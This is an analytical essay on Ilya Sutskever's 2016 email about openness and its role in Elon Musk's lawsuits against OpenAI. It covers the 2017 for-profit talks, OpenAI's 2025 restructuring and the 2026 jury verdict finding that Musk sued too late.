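The journalist Alex Kantrowitz drew a harsher conclusion from the parenthesis that OpenAI had cut, arguing in TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* that the open part of OpenAI had been "more of a recruiting tactic than a dedication to open source". He thought the email clashed with the company's early public stance and did not fully match its certificate of incorporation either.

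Evidence in Musk's complaint also supports this view, though he included it for other reasons. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to be a neutral group that collaborated widely, and added in parentheses that this was the best way "to bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution". On launch day Musk wrote that the "most important consideration is recruitment of the best people". Google was offering researchers lavish pay not to join OpenAI, but OpenAI could offer them the freedom to publish.

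Kantrowitz went too far when he paraphrased Sutskever as calling open sourcing "mostly a recruiting ploy", which the email does not say. Sutskever gave recruitment as the reason to keep sharing for the time being, in an aside to colleagues who already knew the other reasons. A policy that attracts staff can also be sincere, and nothing in the email suggests that the founders had been lying when they told Steven Levy that many AIs would be safer than one. The email does suggest that by January 2016 Sutskever no longer thought this argument would remain valid all the way to AGI.

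Kantrowitz also noticed that OpenAI's position depended on how close it was to AGI. OpenAI had to be close to AGI to justify secrecy under the email's reasoning. But Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, so OpenAI had to say it hadn't reached AGI to keep Microsoft as its main investor. Being close to AGI but not there yet met both requirements, and could do so for years. Kantrowitz asked Musk whether making such admissions public would make the lawsuit worthwhile even if Musk lost, but got no reply before the article was published.

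### Responsible secrecy, poorly disclosed

Others saw nothing wrong with secrecy. On 2 March, before the email came out, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argued about the lawsuit online with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who favours open source AI. "Would you open source the manhattan project?" Khosla asked, in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). Altman had made the same comparison when he first proposed the laboratory to Musk in May 2015. He wanted a "Manhattan Project" for AI whose technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit", although the original project kept its technology from most of the world. Khosla was worried about an economic war with China rather than a hard takeoff, and he had money at stake, but the comparison doesn't depend on his view of China or his investment.

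If advanced AI could be that dangerous, a laboratory should decide early that it will not publish everything, and Sutskever deserves some credit for raising this in OpenAI's first month. But the founders can be blamed for keeping quiet about it. OpenAI did not tell the public that it expected to publish less until its Charter of April 2018, twenty-seven months after the email. In the meantime, it told the US tax authorities that sharing research was central to its mission and told California that it wanted to share its plans openly. Musk has little cause to complain, since he was one of the four people who knew, but researchers who joined in those years because they believed the eventual technology would be open have more reason to.

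The founders could reply that a two-paragraph email was not a policy, and that they had nothing definite to announce. That is fair for January 2016, but less convincing by September, when OpenAI applied for its tax exemption. The Charter later gave the warning in one sentence, and the founders could have written a similar one at any time. This reading seems the fairest of the public ones, because it accounts for both the danger in the email's first paragraph and the temporary openness in the second.

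### What "Yup" can bear

Musk answered the several claims in Sutskever's email with one word. The most natural assumption is that he agreed with the email in general, without necessarily considering each claim. How much his agreement matters depends on what kind of claim he was agreeing to.

Musk did accept the forecast that it would make sense to be less open as AI approached. That forecast even counts against his lawsuit, because his complaint alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI. If he was right, the time Sutskever had described had arrived by March 2023, and OpenAI was withholding the science as Sutskever had forecast. OpenAI couldn't make full use of this argument, because it denied that GPT-4 was AGI. Even so, agreeing that a future step will be sensible doesn't authorise the other party to take it at any time and for any reason.

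Musk also accepted the email's definition of "open", which was that everyone should benefit. This is the part of the email most useful to OpenAI, because it shifts the argument from what OpenAI published to whether its benefits reached people. OpenAI made that argument in the post, citing a free product with hundreds of millions of users and a group that had made farming advice in Kenya and India a hundred times cheaper. Musk's complaint about the paywall still has some force under this definition, but his later claim that the name meant open source has very little.

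"Yup" is much harder to read as a change in terms. Sutskever did not propose one, and he was not among the three men who had supposedly made the Founding Agreement. The certificate of incorporation kept its open-source clause for another four years, so nobody at OpenAI seems to have treated the exchange as settling the matter. Both sides were also selective about casual emails. Musk wanted "Agree on all" to count as a binding promise, while OpenAI's lawyers said such documents showed "no promises to Musk" even though its founders relied on "Yup". OpenAI's position is easier to defend, because a word too casual to make a contract can still show what the writer understood.

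OpenAI can argue that the email covers secrecy for commercial reasons. It can point out that Sutskever's words, "totally OK to not share the science", contain no condition about motive, and that they follow from his definition of openness rather than from the danger of a hard takeoff. If openness is only about who benefits, it doesn't matter why the science is secret. Musk can point out that the email's preceding paragraph is entirely about an unscrupulous builder of unsafe AI, and that the message from Hassabis that started the thread was also about safety. Nobody in the thread mentioned revenue, investors or competitors' products. Musk's argument is stronger, because someone who agrees to secrecy in a conversation about preventing a catastrophe hasn't agreed to secrecy that protects sales, even if the wording is broad enough to include it.

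### The end of the state case

No judge in the state case decided any of this. The court granted OpenAI's request to designate the lawsuit as complex, which gave it a dedicated judge. Many commentators mocked Musk for suing over a contract he couldn't produce, though Jason Lohr, a San Francisco lawyer, told Gazetteer SF that people were underestimating the importance of the case. In the spring OpenAI asked the court to throw out the claims, calling the Founding Agreement "make-believe", according to Law360's *‘Make Believe’ Can’t Form Basis Of Lawsuit* (2024). It filed a demurrer, which is an argument that a complaint fails even if everything alleged in it is true. A judge deciding a demurrer generally considers only the complaint and its exhibits, so a ruling would probably not have addressed the email.

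Malay Mail's *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024) reported that Musk's lawyers dropped the case without giving a reason on 11 June 2024, the day before the hearing was due. The filing gave no details of any settlement. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024) noted that the case was dismissed without prejudice, which left Musk free to sue again.

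## The email in the federal case and the restructuring, 2024 to 2026

Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court in Oakland, California. He and xAI eventually brought 26 claims against OpenAI, and in November he added Microsoft as a defendant. The claims rested on two alleged promises, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. The 2016 email is evidence only about the open-source promise. The most important evidence about the nonprofit promise comes from 2017, when the founders tried and failed to agree on a for-profit company.

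### The 2017 negotiations

A project to play the video game Dota 2 helped convince OpenAI that it needed far more computing power, and therefore far more money. Brockman told the jury that the program got twice as good each time its developers doubled the number of processors (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026). In August 2017, Altman suggested a for-profit in which he, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever would hold equal shares. Musk refused. By Brockman's account, Musk said he could start another AI company with a single tweet, and he wanted a large stake because he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars.

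The founders then considered giving Musk most of what he wanted. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes a plan under which he would have owned a majority of the new company and filled four seats on a 12-member board, with one seat for each of the other three founders. Musk testified that his majority would soon have shrunk as investors joined. Altman testified that Musk also wanted control to pass to his children when he died, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

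In September Brockman and Sutskever objected in a 955-word joint email (The Ringer, 2026). They told Musk that the plan gave him a path to absolute control over AGI, although they had all founded OpenAI to prevent an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever's main objection to Musk's terms was now the danger of concentrated power, which he had not mentioned in his 2016 email.

Musk replied that this was "the final straw". He said the others could either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would give no more money until they committed themselves. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Shivon Zilis, who later joined OpenAI's board and has helped run several of Musk's businesses, told Musk that Brockman wanted to keep it too.

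These exchanges weaken both sides' cases. Musk had been negotiating for a majority stake in a for-profit weeks before he insisted on a nonprofit, so it is hard to believe that nonprofit status was always a condition of his gifts. But in November Brockman wrote in a private note that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they were "doing b-corp" (a kind of for-profit) three months later, "then it was a lie". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes the note from the judge's ruling. The founders were arguing about ownership and control, and said little about openness.

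### From 26 claims to two promises

By late 2024 OpenAI was planning to free its business from the nonprofit's control, and Musk asked the court to stop it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025. She had to decide whether Musk's donations had probably created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated assets for their intended charitable purpose. She called that question "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). The founders' emails were "highly suggestive" but not enough, and there was evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

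Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* that Musk and OpenAI had never drawn up a gift agreement, so a court would have to work out the terms of the gifts from informal messages. Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would be inclined to block the conversion if there was a trust, and she offered an early trial.

This approach made the 2016 email potentially important, because if Altman's assurances in 2017 can help establish the terms of Musk's gifts, so can Musk's reply to the email, "Yup". He wrote it before making most of his donations, and it suggests that he expected the openness to be temporary. The reply can't help OpenAI against the claim that it broke its promise to be a nonprofit, because a laboratory can keep its research secret and still be a charity.

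Yet OpenAI made no visible use of the email in its motion for summary judgment of 17 October 2025, which asked the judge to reject the remaining claims without a trial. OpenAI (2025) blacked out many passages in the public copy, and one of them could refer to the email, but its main arguments didn't require it. The judge had already dismissed Musk's claim of an express contract, and Musk had dropped his claim of an implied one eight days before the motion, so the "Founding Agreement" at the centre of his 2024 state lawsuit was no longer part of the case. His remaining claims were for breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, and unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense.

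OpenAI mainly argued that Musk had no right to bring the trust claim. He had given his money to Y Combinator and to donor-advised funds, which then passed it on. Donors to such funds, which are charitable accounts, get an immediate tax deduction and give up legal control of the money. OpenAI also argued that the gifts were for its general purposes. The only restrictions Musk's lawyers could identify were those in OpenAI's public documents, such as its certificate of incorporation, and restrictions of that kind apply to every gift to a charity.

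That argument matters for the open-source promise because the certificate that applied when Musk gave most of his money contained the open-source clause. OpenAI quoted the clause in its motion and argued that a donor like Musk could not enforce it, and that this power belonged mainly to the state attorney general. It did not argue that the clause had been meaningless. California's attorney general had already turned down Musk's application to sue on the state's behalf. So the clause had wide exceptions, and very few people could take OpenAI to court over it.

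Musk based his fraud claim on the September 2017 assurances about keeping the nonprofit, not on openness. OpenAI replied that the assurances were expressions of feeling rather than statements of fact, that Musk had stopped his large quarterly donations by then, and that he sued after the three-year statute of limitations had expired.

On 15 January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. She held that Musk's use of intermediaries did not prevent him from suing, because barring such suits would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce. She found the evidence of a trust unclear, but said Musk claimed to have attached two fundamental terms to his gifts: "that OpenAI be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit". A jury would therefore hear about both terms, although the evidence for and against each was quite different.

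| | OpenAI would be open source | OpenAI would remain a nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Best evidence for the promise | The 2015 certificate: "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | The certificate's charitable purposes; the assurances of September 2017 |
| Best evidence against it | Musk's "Yup" in January 2016; his agreement in 2015 to keep discussing what to open source | Musk's attempt in 2017 to own most of a for-profit |
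| What OpenAI did later | Withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020 and GPT-4's methods in 2023 | Created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and restructured it in 2025 |
| Bearing of the 2016 email | Direct | None |

### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, between the motion and the ruling. It had abandoned the plan to end the nonprofit's control. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. At OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion, the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. The foundation's stake has since fallen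 to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to about 23.3%.

OpenAI announced all this under the title "Built to benefit everyone", which is close to the meaning Sutskever gave the word "Open" in 2016. The foundation said it would begin by committing $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI's dangers. According to Local News Matters, Brockman defended OpenAI's record on the same grounds when he testified, citing the nonprofit's large stake, its public health work and a partnership on Alzheimer's research.

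This is more than the email offered, since Sutskever had named no way of delivering the benefits. But the restructuring also removed the limit on investors' profits that he had defended in 2023. Under the old system, the nonprofit was entitled to whatever remained once investors and staff had received their maximum returns. Suppose those maximum returns added up to *C* and the company turned out to be worth *V*. The nonprofit would have received *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was smaller than *C*. With 26% of the shares, it receives 0.26 × *V*. The old system is better for the nonprofit when

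*V* − *C* > 0.26 × *V*, that is, when *V* is more than about 1.35 × *C*.

The foundation therefore does better under the new system if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and worse if AGI makes the company extremely valuable. Sutskever's email was about the second case. The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which could narrow the gap.

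The restructuring only partly meets the email's standard that everyone should benefit. It gives a charity a large and valuable stake, but the public has no claim on that charity, and its directors decide what to fund. Nearly all of them also sat on the company's board at the start, so the change did little to spread control of the technology. Some people benefit far more directly. Brockman's stake, for example, was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial, more than the foundation's initial commitment. The email doesn't rule that out, because Sutskever didn't specify how much everyone should benefit or in what proportion.

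The restructuring gave OpenAI more freedom to share, because a revised agreement with Microsoft allowed it to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. However, OpenAI did not take on any duty to publish its research.

### "Yup" before the jury

The trial began in late April 2026 with a jury of nine. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, said in his opening statement that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit forever or "open-source everything", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Musk's 2024 complaint alleged a narrower promise, which was harder to deny.

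Savitt questioned Musk about the 2016 email on 30 April. According to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, he went through several messages, including the "yup", in which Musk had seemed content to discuss what OpenAI would and would not open source. Savitt then got Musk to admit that xAI's advanced Grok models were not yet open source. This admission damaged Musk's claim to care about openness as a principle. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI owed him, since xAI was not a charity and had not asked for donations.

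The jury heard little about the reasoning behind the email. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." That was a sensible way to keep the case manageable, but it left Musk's lawyers little room to argue that he had said "Yup" only to secrecy for safety reasons, since they were not supposed to discuss the danger the founders had in mind.

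Savitt also used messages like this one to argue that Musk had known for years where OpenAI was heading and had waited too long to sue. *Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot* describes him asking why Musk had not sued earlier and repeatedly pointing to emails in which other founders discussed closing the technology or making money from it. The 2016 email is only modest support for this argument, because Sutskever was telling Musk what OpenAI would probably do one day, and Musk could hardly have sued over a forecast.

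Brockman's testimony supplied better evidence about early secrecy. He said OpenAI had decided not to open source its Dota 2 work, partly because DeepMind was working on a similar project with a different game and "had nothing" yet. The program beat a leading professional player in August 2017. OpenAI was then still giving away Gym and its code for standard learning methods, and it published a detailed paper on the Dota 2 system in December 2019. But it was already holding back its most impressive work, partly to stay ahead of a rival, eight months before it told the public in its Charter to expect less publishing. By the email's reasoning, sharing everything was still the right strategy at that point, and a program that plays a video game posed no risk of a hard takeoff.

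Brockman also said that when Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, Musk planned to build AGI at Tesla and to keep the work secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it". If Brockman remembered this correctly, Musk was willing to keep AI work secret for business reasons, as he accused OpenAI of doing. But Brockman was a defendant with billions of dollars at stake, and Musk's plans for Tesla did not release OpenAI from any promise it had made.

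Sutskever testified on 11 May 2026 that OpenAI's mission was larger than its structure, and he put his own stake in the company at about $7 billion. In 2016 he had treated publishing science as a means that OpenAI could abandon while keeping its goal. He now treated the nonprofit form the same way, though he had said in 2023 that he would prefer OpenAI to remain a nonprofit until its work was done. His stake gave him a reason to defend the restructuring, but he was not an ally of Altman, whom he had voted to fire in 2023, and Musk's lawyers used his testimony to attack Altman's honesty.

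In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy again brought up xAI. She asked why Musk had not founded a nonprofit, open source company if he really believed that AGI belonged in one. "He launched it as a for-profit," she said of xAI, as KTVU reported. She also argued that any charitable trust had ended in September 2020, when Musk's contributions stopped, and that he had not proved a violation before then. But OpenAI removed the open-source clause from its certificate in April 2020, while Musk was still contributing to its rent, so the dates help OpenAI less than she implied.

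### The verdict and the appeal

By the end of the trial, much depended on when Musk should have realised that something was wrong. He sued in August 2024, and with a three-year limit, his lawsuit was in time only if he had no good reason to suspect a breach before August 2021. PBS reported that he described three phases in his view of his co-founders: enthusiasm, then a loss of confidence, and finally, in late 2022, the thought that "these guys are betraying their promise". If he first had reason to sue then, his lawsuit was in time.

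OpenAI had evidence that he did. Altman had sent Musk a four-page outline of the for-profit plan in 2018, and Musk admitted on the stand, "I didn't read the whole document", according to The Verge. In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit subsidiary, and Musk asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in it. Musk had also publicly criticised the GPT-3 licence in a September 2020 post, almost four years before he filed the federal case. He later excused GPT-3 because its methods were public, but the post shows that he already suspected OpenAI of abandoning openness.

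On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It had deliberated for less than two hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she adopted it, saying that substantial evidence supported it. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the statute of limitations (The Decoder, 2026). They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had promised to be open source, or what "Yup" meant.

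Besides money, Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The verdict left the restructuring and both men in place, without a ruling on whether OpenAI had been entitled to restructure. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* also notes that this question went unanswered. It describes open source as a key principle of OpenAI's founding charter, which overstates the certificate's cautiously worded clause.

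Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote of the alleged theft of a charity. He had just lost on that question. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he warned of a precedent for looting charities and said OpenAI "was founded to benefit all of humanity". He did not mention open source there, and his description of OpenAI's purpose was much the same as the one Sutskever had sent him in 2016.

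No court appears to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026. Musk would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late, which is difficult because appeals courts usually defer to trial courts on questions of fact. Even if he succeeded, the case would probably go to another trial, and only then might a court decide whether OpenAI had promised him it would be open source.
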